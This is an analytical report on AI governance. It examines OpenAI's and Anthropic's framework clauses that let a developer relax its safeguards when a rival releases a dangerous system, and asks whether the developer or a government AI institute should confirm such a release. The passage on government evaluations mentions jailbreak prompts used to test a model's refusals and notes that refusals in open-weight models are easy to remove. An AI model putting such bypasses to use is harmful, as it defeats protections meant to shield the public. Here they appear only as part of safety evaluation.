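# Who Should Confirm That a Rival AI Developer Released a Dangerous System Without Adequate Safeguards

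## What the clauses say and what has to be found

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which a company that builds the most capable AI systems explains how it tests them for dangerous abilities and what protections it will have in place before going further. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the policy institute GovAI. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on them.

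A capability threshold describes something a system can do that would make severe harm more likely. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry once it can meaningfully help a person with only basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if, among other things, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A safeguard makes such an ability less likely to lead to harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, monitor use, restrict risky features to vetted customers, and guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High system and, for a Critical one, during development too.

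Safeguards use resources. OpenAI's newest monitoring uses roughly 20% extra computing, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Safeguards also achieve less if a rival sells the same ability with no protections, because an attacker can go to the rival. Some frameworks therefore contain what this report calls a relaxation trigger, an event at a rival that permits a developer to lower its own safeguards or that ends a commitment to keep them. The invoking developer is the company that wants to rely on the trigger. Somebody has to find that the event really happened, either the invoking developer or a confirmer, meaning any other body with the job of deciding.

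### OpenAI's clause

Section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, carries the title "Marginal risk". Marginal risk is the risk that one developer's system adds to the risk that other systems already pose. OpenAI considers the possibility that another frontier developer might "develop or release" a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to its own commitments. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, but only if:

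- it assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to back up that claim.

OpenAI does not define "rigorously confirm", and the section does not list acceptable evidence or assign the task to anyone in particular. Under the framework's ordinary procedure, the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders, would make a recommendation, the company's leadership would decide, and a committee of the board would oversee the decision. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence but does not have to. The framework's provisions for third-party testing apply to OpenAI's own models.

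"Rigorously confirm" is a demanding standard, especially compared with the one OpenAI applies to itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 on its legal obligations, says the company has treated its own models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. It did this with its Astra model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. On September 1, it wrote in *Path to Astra* that it believed the model met the threshold. Both standards err toward caution, because doubt about its own model leads OpenAI to add safeguards and doubt about a rival's model leads it to keep them. But even with full access to its own system, OpenAI needed about three and a half weeks to get from "cannot rule out" to a positive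 finding, and section 4.3 requires a positive finding about another developer's system.

OpenAI says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". This requirement sets a minimum level of protection, but the weaker the rival's protections are, the lower that minimum is. A third company with the same clause and stricter commitments could then cite OpenAI's reduced safeguards as its own trigger. All of the companies would end up less safe than they had promised, even if each remained a little safer than the one it cited.

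Section 4.2 also allows a rival's conduct to influence OpenAI's deployment decisions, though less conspicuously. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for a planned deployment are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with "any public evidence of the safeguards applied for those models". OpenAI does not require rigorous confirmation or public acknowledgement for this review. A rival's release with weak safeguards could therefore help persuade the group that OpenAI's planned safeguards are sufficient, without OpenAI having to invoke section 4.3. Readers cannot tell from the framework how much weight the group gives this input. A confirmer with authority only over section 4.3 would have no control over its use.

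A rival's release may affect OpenAI's safeguards but not its High threshold, at least in biology and chemistry. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices against the tools available in 2021, so a dangerous release in 2026 would not raise the baseline for later models.

The April 2025 text may not last. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building, as Constantin reported. No successor seems to have appeared by the end of November. OpenAI classified Astra under the existing framework in September, and on November 5 it rated another model Critical under its safety framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated November 18, describes new safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough)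 and a safety review at each stage of development. The Frontier Governance Framework contains no clause about rivals, and when it came out, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Section 4.3 is therefore probably still in force.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic used to have a clause much like OpenAI's, and Williams and Freund trace its history. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the second version went much further, allowing Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then put significant effort into making the case for regulation to the US government.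 The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate measures, and many readers took that as binding.

Before version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic started from strong protections and could lower them if competitors fell short. Now, as Williams and Freund describe it, the company starts from a lower level and goes higher only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Some commitments hold whatever rivals do, above all the existing "ASL-3" protections against theft and misuse, and Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. The more ambitious measures became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue,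 those with the weakest protections set the pace.

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1, effective April 2, contains the commitments that depend on competitors. They cover three scenarios.

"Anthropic in the lead" applies when the company has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes its lead is significant.

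"Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and will delay its own work if necessary.

"General upleveling" applies when there is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily promise any delay.

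Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that in many cases "we will not have enough information to determine that the relevant scenario ...", and that it will have to use its best judgment.

Part of the difficulty is the term "highly capable", which covers both models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost and a situation in which AI progress runs at double the rate expected without significant AI contributions to research, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. This is hard to measure inside one's own company, and harder at a rival. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. METR published this after Anthropic had agreed to let it assess the company's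 models and safety practices. It is unclear whether METR's figure measures exactly what the policy means by doubling, but it suggests that the scenarios about highly capable models could soon have practical consequences.

Anthropic's policy also covers rivals in its rules for Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic may conclude that the industry's systems pose a high absolute risk, but justify going ahead partly because its own contribution is comparatively small. It must then describe how its capabilities and protections compare with those of relevant competitors, and how the comparison affected its assessment. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to hold it to its public mission, must explicitly approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible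 Scaling Officer. This is a real check that OpenAI's section 4.3 lacks, but it consists of the company's own governing bodies reviewing a report by its own staff. Outside reviewers may comment on Risk Reports, but their subject is Anthropic's systems.

Anthropic has since released three more versions of the policy. Anthropic (2026) mentions no change to Appendix A in its notes on versions 3.2 and 3.3, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (2026), effective July 8, still lists the appendix under the same title.

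### Nobody outside, and no known use

Neither company names an outside party to do the confirming. This is a little surprising in Anthropic's case, because elsewhere in the same policy the company argues that its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies might do this voluntarily in the shorter run. Such a body would produce the evidence that Appendix A needs, but Anthropic does not point this out.

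Neither clause appears to have been used. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any use of its clause, and no such acknowledgement is known. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead with weak protections, "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic instead rewrote its policy. Williams and Freund say the company could have kept the pause commitment and honoured it, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. They think the last option was the most honest. They may be right, but the change shows the limits of any confirmation step. A confirmer can rule on whether a trigger has occurred, but it has no say when a developer amends the framework that contains the trigger. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose any amendment, and the Board must approve it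 in consultation with the Trust.

The OpenAI and Anthropic clauses above should not be treated as representative of the whole industry. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have their own frameworks, and a reader would have to check the current texts to know whether anything in the two clauses also applies to those companies.

### Which way the burden of proof runs

If a rival releases a powerful system and discloses nothing about its safeguards, OpenAI cannot rigorously confirm that they are inadequate, so OpenAI's own safeguards stay in place. Anthropic, in the same case, has no strong evidence that the rival can argue convincingly for safety. Its commitment to match competitors with strong safety measures requires such evidence for all relevant competitors, so one rival that discloses nothing is enough to keep the commitment from binding.

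The burden matters because findings about rivals will often be wrong or missing. A false trigger is a finding that the event at the rival happened when it did not, and a missed trigger is a failure to find an event that did happen. Under OpenAI's clause, missing evidence leads to missed triggers, so the company keeps maintaining protections that a rival's release has partly undone. Under Anthropic's commitment to match safe competitors, missing evidence has the same effect as a false trigger, because Anthropic has no obligation to match its competitors even if all of them are in fact safe. Anthropic's default is the worse of the two for anyone worried mainly about catastrophe.

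A developer might also claim that the trigger has occurred as a pretext for relaxing its own requirements, without believing the claim. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's old escape clause would have created an incentive to argue that the marginal increase in risk was small even when it was not. OpenAI's clause creates the same incentive, though OpenAI would have to accuse a particular rival in public and defend the accusation. A pretext would take less effort under Anthropic's current wording, because the company could conclude that the evidence of everyone else's safety was not quite strong enough, without accusing anyone.

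A confirmer would do a different job at each company. At OpenAI it would check the company's evidence that a rival had behaved badly, and the safeguards would stay where they were until it agreed. At Anthropic it would have to certify that every relevant competitor had behaved well, and Anthropic would have no duty to match anyone until it did. A slow or timid confirmer would therefore err toward caution at OpenAI and toward laxity at Anthropic. Adding the sentence "no change without outside confirmation" to both frameworks would strengthen OpenAI's but do little for Anthropic's, or even weaken it. To get the same protection, Anthropic would have to treat the commitment as binding unless the confirmer found that some competitor could not make the case for safety.

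The commitment for "Anthropic in the lead" has a gap that a confirmer could fill more easily. It takes effect only with clear evidence, but it ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and the wording doesn't require evidence for that belief.

### Four questions inside one finding

Confirming that a rival released a dangerous system without adequate safeguards means answering at least four questions, and a body that is good at answering one may be useless at another.

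Whoever confirms the release has to find out whether the rival's system reaches a threshold set by the developer invoking the clause. The rival may never have tested its system against that threshold. OpenAI tests its own models in versions that almost never refuse, with the best supporting software available, and treats even those results as a lower bound on what the model can do. An outsider with an ordinary customer account would be testing a version that does refuse, so a harmless result would prove little, although a dangerous one would still be substantial evidence.

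*Are its safeguards comparable?* Comparable safeguards are best understood as protections, not necessarily the same ones, that reduce the same risk about as much as those the invoking developer has committed to. OpenAI's framework recognises several routes: a model that reliably refuses, monitoring that catches abusers in time, or access only for people unlikely to cause harm. A rival that sells a barely restricted cyber model to a handful of vetted security firms may be running less risk than one that sells a heavily filtered model to everybody, but a checklist of controls would rate the filtered model as safer. The comparison is also hard because OpenAI's own standard is loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the AI safety community, calls its High standard "super vague" and finds it very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. OpenAI has since argued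 that international standards could supply agreed baselines for the rigour of safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Until such baselines exist, the body making the finding will have to decide what counts as comparable.

*Was the system released, or only developed?* Section 4.3 covers both, while section 4.2 covers only deployments. Anthropic's appendix extends to models that competitors "will soon develop", which is a forecast. A release is usually public, so this may be the easiest of the four questions when the rival has launched a product. Limited releases are harder to judge. CNA reported that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber first to a small group of vetted customers, and neither framework specifies whether a rival's launch of that kind would count the same way as a public one. Development without release is even harder to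 confirm because the evidence is inside the rival company. It can still matter, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and a sufficiently capable one could cause damage from inside the company.

*Did the release change the overall risk?* A rival can release a dangerous system with poor safeguards and still leave the invoking developer's protections nearly as useful as before, for instance if few people can get the system or if the rival fixes it within a week. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of getting the help he needs from the rival's system and a 10% chance of getting it from the invoking developer's. If the two chances are independent, he has a 91% chance of getting help from at least one of them. If the invoking developer then relaxes its safeguards and its 10% becomes 50%, his overall chance rises to 95%. But if the finding about the rival was mistaken and its system would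 have helped him only 20% of the time, the same relaxation raises his overall chance from 28% to 60%.

The damage done by a false trigger therefore depends heavily on a quantity that nobody can observe directly. Estimating it requires different knowledge from answering the other three questions: who the likely attackers are, what else they can obtain, and how quickly they would switch systems. In section 4.3 OpenAI reserves this judgment for itself ("we assess"), so even a confirmer with complete authority over the facts about the rival would not make it unless OpenAI changed the text.

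## The case for leaving the finding to the developer

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves whether a rival's conduct changes what their frameworks require. Each company benefits from its own verdict, which is a sound objection to this arrangement. But letting the companies decide also has advantages, and they would lose some of these if someone else had to agree first.

### Knowing what the thresholds mean

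Capability thresholds need a good deal of interpretation. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers, among other things, automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and somebody has to decide what is reasonable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that, for biology, it is unclear whether a model has to help 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI has to answer such questions, at least implicitly, whenever it classifies one of its own models. It knows which test results it treated as decisive, and it can run the same tests on a rival's product. An outside confirmer would have to infer OpenAI's interpretation from published reports or develop its own.

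A system meets OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Applying this threshold to a rival's system means estimating how much the system would help research at OpenAI, which few people outside the company could do.

But a company that alone knows what its thresholds mean can interpret them differently from case to case. It could set a high bar for counting a threshold as crossed when it tests its own model and a lower one when it tests a rival's, and each interpretation might be defensible by itself. OpenAI could largely prevent this without a confirmer by publishing the interpretation it used for its own latest model and applying the same one to the rival's.

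Familiarity with the thresholds does not help OpenAI assess the rival's safeguards, which it can only see from the outside, like everyone else. It can test the rival's product and read what the rival publishes, but the rival may not publish much. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its own disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety. If the rival does the same, OpenAI will have little more to go on than the rival's own account of its safeguards.

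### Acting quickly and answering for it

OpenAI could act on a finding within days, because its framework does not require it to wait for anyone. Speed matters most for safety when its own safeguards also hinder defenders. If a rival releases a model that finds security flaws for anyone who asks, hospitals and banks would want an equally good tool to find the flaws first, but the filters OpenAI built to stop attackers may block their requests too. Keeping the filters would then reduce safety as well as revenue, although OpenAI could often avoid this by giving vetted defenders access instead of relaxing the filters for everyone.

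A developer that makes the finding alone is solely accountable for it. If a confirmer approved the relaxation and an attacker then misused the model, OpenAI could blame the confirmer. Under the current clause, OpenAI has to acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to show that it has. The clause doesn't explicitly require OpenAI to name the rival, but OpenAI could hardly support the comparison without doing so. A named rival would have good reason to contest a false claim, and it knows its own safeguards better than any confirmer could. This is probably the best reason to think that a developer's mistakes would be corrected if it made its finding publicly. It is a weaker reason if the rival doesn't care about its reputation for safety or prefers to keep its safeguards secret. The rival's objection may also come too late, since the clause sets no waiting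 period between the acknowledgement and the relaxation.

The public also needs to know what OpenAI claims to have established. OpenAI sets no standard of proof for "rigorously confirm", so it could use the phrase whether it was 60% or 95% sure. It has also described what it would confirm in two ways. In section 4.3, it is the rival's conduct. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the framework, OpenAI promised to first confirm "that the risk landscape has actually changed". This second claim is harder to confirm because it requires evidence about attackers as well as the rival. Anyone trying to show that OpenAI had broken its promise would not know which test to apply.

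### How critics received the clause

The clause came just after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The timing gave readers a reason to wonder whether OpenAI wrote the clause to loosen its rules, though it doesn't show that OpenAI did.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats the clause more favourably than much of the document. The writer did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than a rival, but thought a public promise to do so, with supporting information, was better than the alternative. The clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, which supports letting the developer use it by itself. A company has a reason to insist that its safeguards are fine if it has no legitimate way to relax its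 requirements, or if it expects a confirmer to refuse.

The writer was harsher about the checks around the clause. In its first framework, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluation results. By the writer's account, OpenAI ignored that promise and in 2025 replaced it with outside testing when OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it. The writer also did not expect the Safety Advisory Group or the board to object to what the leadership wanted, or to prevail if they did.

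If the account is accurate, this history hurts the case for self-judgement more than it helps, because self-judgement depends on the company keeping promises that nobody else enforces. It still gives the case some support. A company that gave up a general promise of outside audits would probably also give up a clause that made its freedom to compete depend on an outsider's consent. The public would then also lose the conditions in section 4.3, including the duty to acknowledge a relaxation.

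At least one other critic wanted OpenAI to name the rival and have a trusted third party judge whose protections were stronger. Otherwise two companies could each claim to be the more careful one, and each could relax its safeguards in response to the other. OpenAI's conditions do not rule this out, since the company gives no measure of "more protective", and its announcement does not discuss the problem. In late November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common safety standards and shared capability benchmarks for the industry, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Someone would still have to judge disputes over whose protections are stronger, but common standards would make them easier to settle.

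### Karnofsky's argument against binding commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, explained the reasoning in a post. He argues that a rigid commitment is only as good as the forecast behind it. A commitment based on a correct forecast makes it harder for the company to do the wrong thing later, but one based on a mistaken forecast can force the company into expensive measures that achieve little. The staff carrying out those measures will tend to follow the wording of the commitment and forget its purpose. After working under the old policy, he concluded that good commitments are harder to write than he had thought.

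He is especially wary of commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic often cannot tell what protections a competitor has or how capable its unreleased models are. If Anthropic promised to pause unless it had positive evidence about its competitors, it could have to pause merely because it lacked information, even if nobody thought pausing was wise.

The same reasoning applies to requiring an outside body's consent. If that body could not get the evidence, or lost its funding or staff, the developer would have to keep its safeguards whatever the rival had done. A developer that judges for itself can act on incomplete evidence, publish its reasons and face criticism.

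Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's own models shows how incomplete the evidence can be. The company activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort that included a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A confirmer asked for a definite verdict on somebody else's model would often be unable to give one.

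This is a serious problem for any confirmer, but OpenAI's clause has the same problem without one. OpenAI promised rigorous confirmation, so it would have to abandon its own wording to relax on a judgement call. Karnofsky's argument therefore supports a looser standard more than it supports a particular choice of judge.

Another part of Karnofsky's account favours an outside judge. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the protections were on track, although he did not think the company had actually made unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund also report that Anthropic thought its old policy had given it an incentive not to declare thresholds reached. A relaxation trigger creates the opposite incentive, to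 find that the rival's model is dangerous and its protections poor. Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the severe consequences so that the assessors could be candid. That doesn't work for a relaxation trigger, whose only purpose is to have consequences, so the remaining way to relieve the pressure is to have someone else make the finding.

He might answer that a company would rather drop a commitment than submit to that. He may be right, but dropping a commitment takes time. Karnofsky began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, and Anthropic released it a year later. For a company in a hurry to respond to a rival's launch, a confirmer that took a month would be faster.

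### Holding back the careful developer

Anthropic objects to pausing alone partly because, if it fell behind, it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit", in the words of its policy, quoted by Williams and Freund. The argument presumably rests on a few practical facts: researchers learn most about dangerous models by studying them, the work needs revenue, and governments and other companies listen more to a leader than to a company that has dropped out. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, so it matters who they are.

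If that is right, a confirmer that keeps a careful company waiting could do harm even if its eventual answer is correct. The amount of harm depends on what the company has to do while it waits. At OpenAI's High level, it has to pay for monitoring, filters and security, but it can keep developing and selling models. At the Critical level, the framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This makes the argument much stronger at the Critical level, although a false trigger would also be much more dangerous there.

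Recent events suggest that careful developers can tolerate some delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, November 30, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*) and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial in an industry whose leading American companies are often only a few months apart. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and acknowledged a competitive disadvantage, People Matters reported.

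Neither company appears to have made its pause depend on a finding about a rival. Waiting did not stop Anthropic from doing safety research, and the company assigned more people to that work. But a pause of a few weeks is a mild test, and each company chose its own pause and can end it. The pauses also came within a few months of each other, so neither company fell as far behind the other as it would have by pausing alone. They don't show what a year's delay would do.

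A careful developer also may not need to lead the field to influence its rivals. Anthropic says it wants a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible practices are workable and rivals copy them. Amodei's example is recruitment: when candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic because of a certain practice, those companies become interested in it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company can do this from second place, and says that Amodei admits it. The objection seems right on this point. Anthropic has to be close enough to the front for good candidates to want to work there, but it doesn't have to lead, and only a long delay would leave it too far behind.

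### How states judge for themselves

International law offers a well-developed example of self-judgement in the countermeasure. This is an act that would normally break a state's obligations, such as suspending an aviation agreement, taken in response to another state's breach of an obligation towards it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility and the accompanying commentary. A state may decide for itself, without a court's permission, that another state has wronged it, but if it is mistaken, it is responsible for its own breach.

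The articles limit this freedom. Before acting, the injured state must call on the other state to comply, announce its decision to respond and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Its response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it must end once the other state has met its obligations. The response may not breach some obligations, such as those protecting fundamental human rights.

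A correct accusation does not by itself justify the response. Hungary abandoned its share of a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river on its own territory. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary had no right to abandon the work, but that Czechoslovakia's response was also unlawful because it was disproportionate. Similarly, OpenAI's clause does not allow it to relax its own requirements, even after a correct finding about a rival, if doing so would meaningfully increase the overall risk.

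OpenAI could adopt the duty to give notice without giving anyone a veto. It would tell the rival what it had found and allow a short time for a reply. It might then learn that the finding was wrong, or the rival might fix its safeguards.

The comparison with states supports self-judgement less well on liability for mistakes. International law makes a mistaken state liable to the state it harmed, though states do not always accept a court's jurisdiction. A developer that relaxes its safeguards on a false finding about a rival faces bad publicity and perhaps some legal exposure. California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A prosecutor might therefore be able to act against a developer if he could prove that its finding was a pretext, but an honest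 and reasonable mistake would go unpunished and the safeguards could stay relaxed.

The two cases also differ in who bears the risk. A state must aim its countermeasure at the wrongdoer and may not use it to excuse breaching its obligations to third states. A developer that lowers its safeguards puts hardly any pressure on the rival and exposes the public, who had no part in the rival's release and to whom the developer had promised those safeguards.

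## The case for a government AI institute

A mistaken finding would put the public at risk, and a government institute answers to the public, at least indirectly, through ministers and legislators. It also has no competing product to sell. Some institutes already test the most advanced models, including versions that ordinary customers cannot get.

Three public bodies could plausibly confirm that a developer released a dangerous system without adequate safeguards: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the European Union's AI Office. They differ most in what they can force a developer to do.

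### Mandates and powers

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Its official name changed in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests systems for abilities that could threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses the systems of America's adversaries and the state of international competition.

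No statute sets out these tasks. Nobody in the federal government or at the leading companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). CAISI cannot compel anyone to hand over a model or a document. It works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, and its scientists examine some models before release, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

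CAISI has published findings about named companies, but it may not be free to continue. In late 2024, under an earlier name, it and the UK institute published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). CAISI still published a report on a Chinese model on July 17. By November it had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story.

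AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statute of its own and no direct regulatory powers, so it also depends on developers' cooperation. But it can offer them more than CAISI can, because it has more than three times the staff and roughly six to eight times the money, depending on whether you count a loan to CAISI. Transformer noted that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models both listed vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI. AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. AISI publishes some results about named models itself, and others appear in the developers' documents.

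The AI Office is part of the European Commission and has legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and other information. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model through the developer's interface or to its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales, or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

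The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, with the strictest duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. A system that a rival develops in California and does not offer anywhere is mostly outside the Act's scope. Companies that build on a model have a right to complain about its developer, but companies do not have that right merely for being competitors, so OpenAI could send the EU's AI Office evidence about a rival but could not require it to investigate. The Office must also protect trade secrets, and it does not appear to have published an evaluation of any named company's frontier model.

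### Two evaluations of open-weight models

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) comes close to the work a confirmer would do. Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, so it did not need Z.ai's permission. To check its set-up, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's reported benchmark results.

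CAISI used a method from exam research to combine results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models on one scale. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). On the published scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead should solve it about 91% of the time. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. On a separate scale for cyber tasks, it scored close to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

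ExploitBench, one of the cyber tests, measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the available goals, Opus 4.8 reached 38.1%, GPT-5.5 reached 40.7%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 57.2%. On a set of hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, compared with 48.4% for Opus 4.8 and 70.5% for GPT-5.5.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards by giving it 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, first on their own and then with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). The model refused most of them either way. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack without any openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI treated these results as a lower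 bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

This evaluation fully answers the question about release, because anyone could download the model. It only partly answers the question about capability, because CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with other models but did not test it against OpenAI's or Anthropic's thresholds. CAISI also compared the downloaded model's safeguards with those of the public versions of Opus and GPT-5.5, but did not test Z.ai's own service. It did not estimate whether the release changed the overall risk.

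The scores could still prevent the mistake of treating all models above a threshold as equally capable. If GLM-5.2 were above a developer's cyber threshold, the developer might cite it to relax safeguards on a model as strong as Mythos Preview, which reached more than two and a half times as many goals on ExploitBench. A confirmer that reported only that GLM-5.2 met the threshold would leave out that difference.

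The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used individual cyber tasks and simulated computer networks to compare open-weight models with closed ones, which outsiders can reach only through the developer. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The open models are also much cheaper to run and their safeguards are easy to bypass, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI warned that defenders would have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

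AISI's comparison answers the question about relative cyber capability and, since anyone can download the models, the one about release. It also has some bearing on overall risk. If the gap stays at four to seven months, a cyber ability that OpenAI safeguards today will be available without effective safeguards within about half a year. OpenAI's safeguards would still have delayed attackers by several months, and would probably be protecting stronger models by then. But an institute that agreed to act as confirmer might have to rule on a new open-weight model every few months, and it would often find that the rival's model was over the threshold and poorly protected.

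Closed American models are the harder case, but a public institute could have a large advantage over the invoking developer in testing them. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to give each other such versions of their models. But the companies cooperate with CAISI voluntarily, and they might stop if its findings could help a competitor. If they did, the AI Office would be the only one of the three bodies that could require them to cooperate.

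### Who controls the institutes

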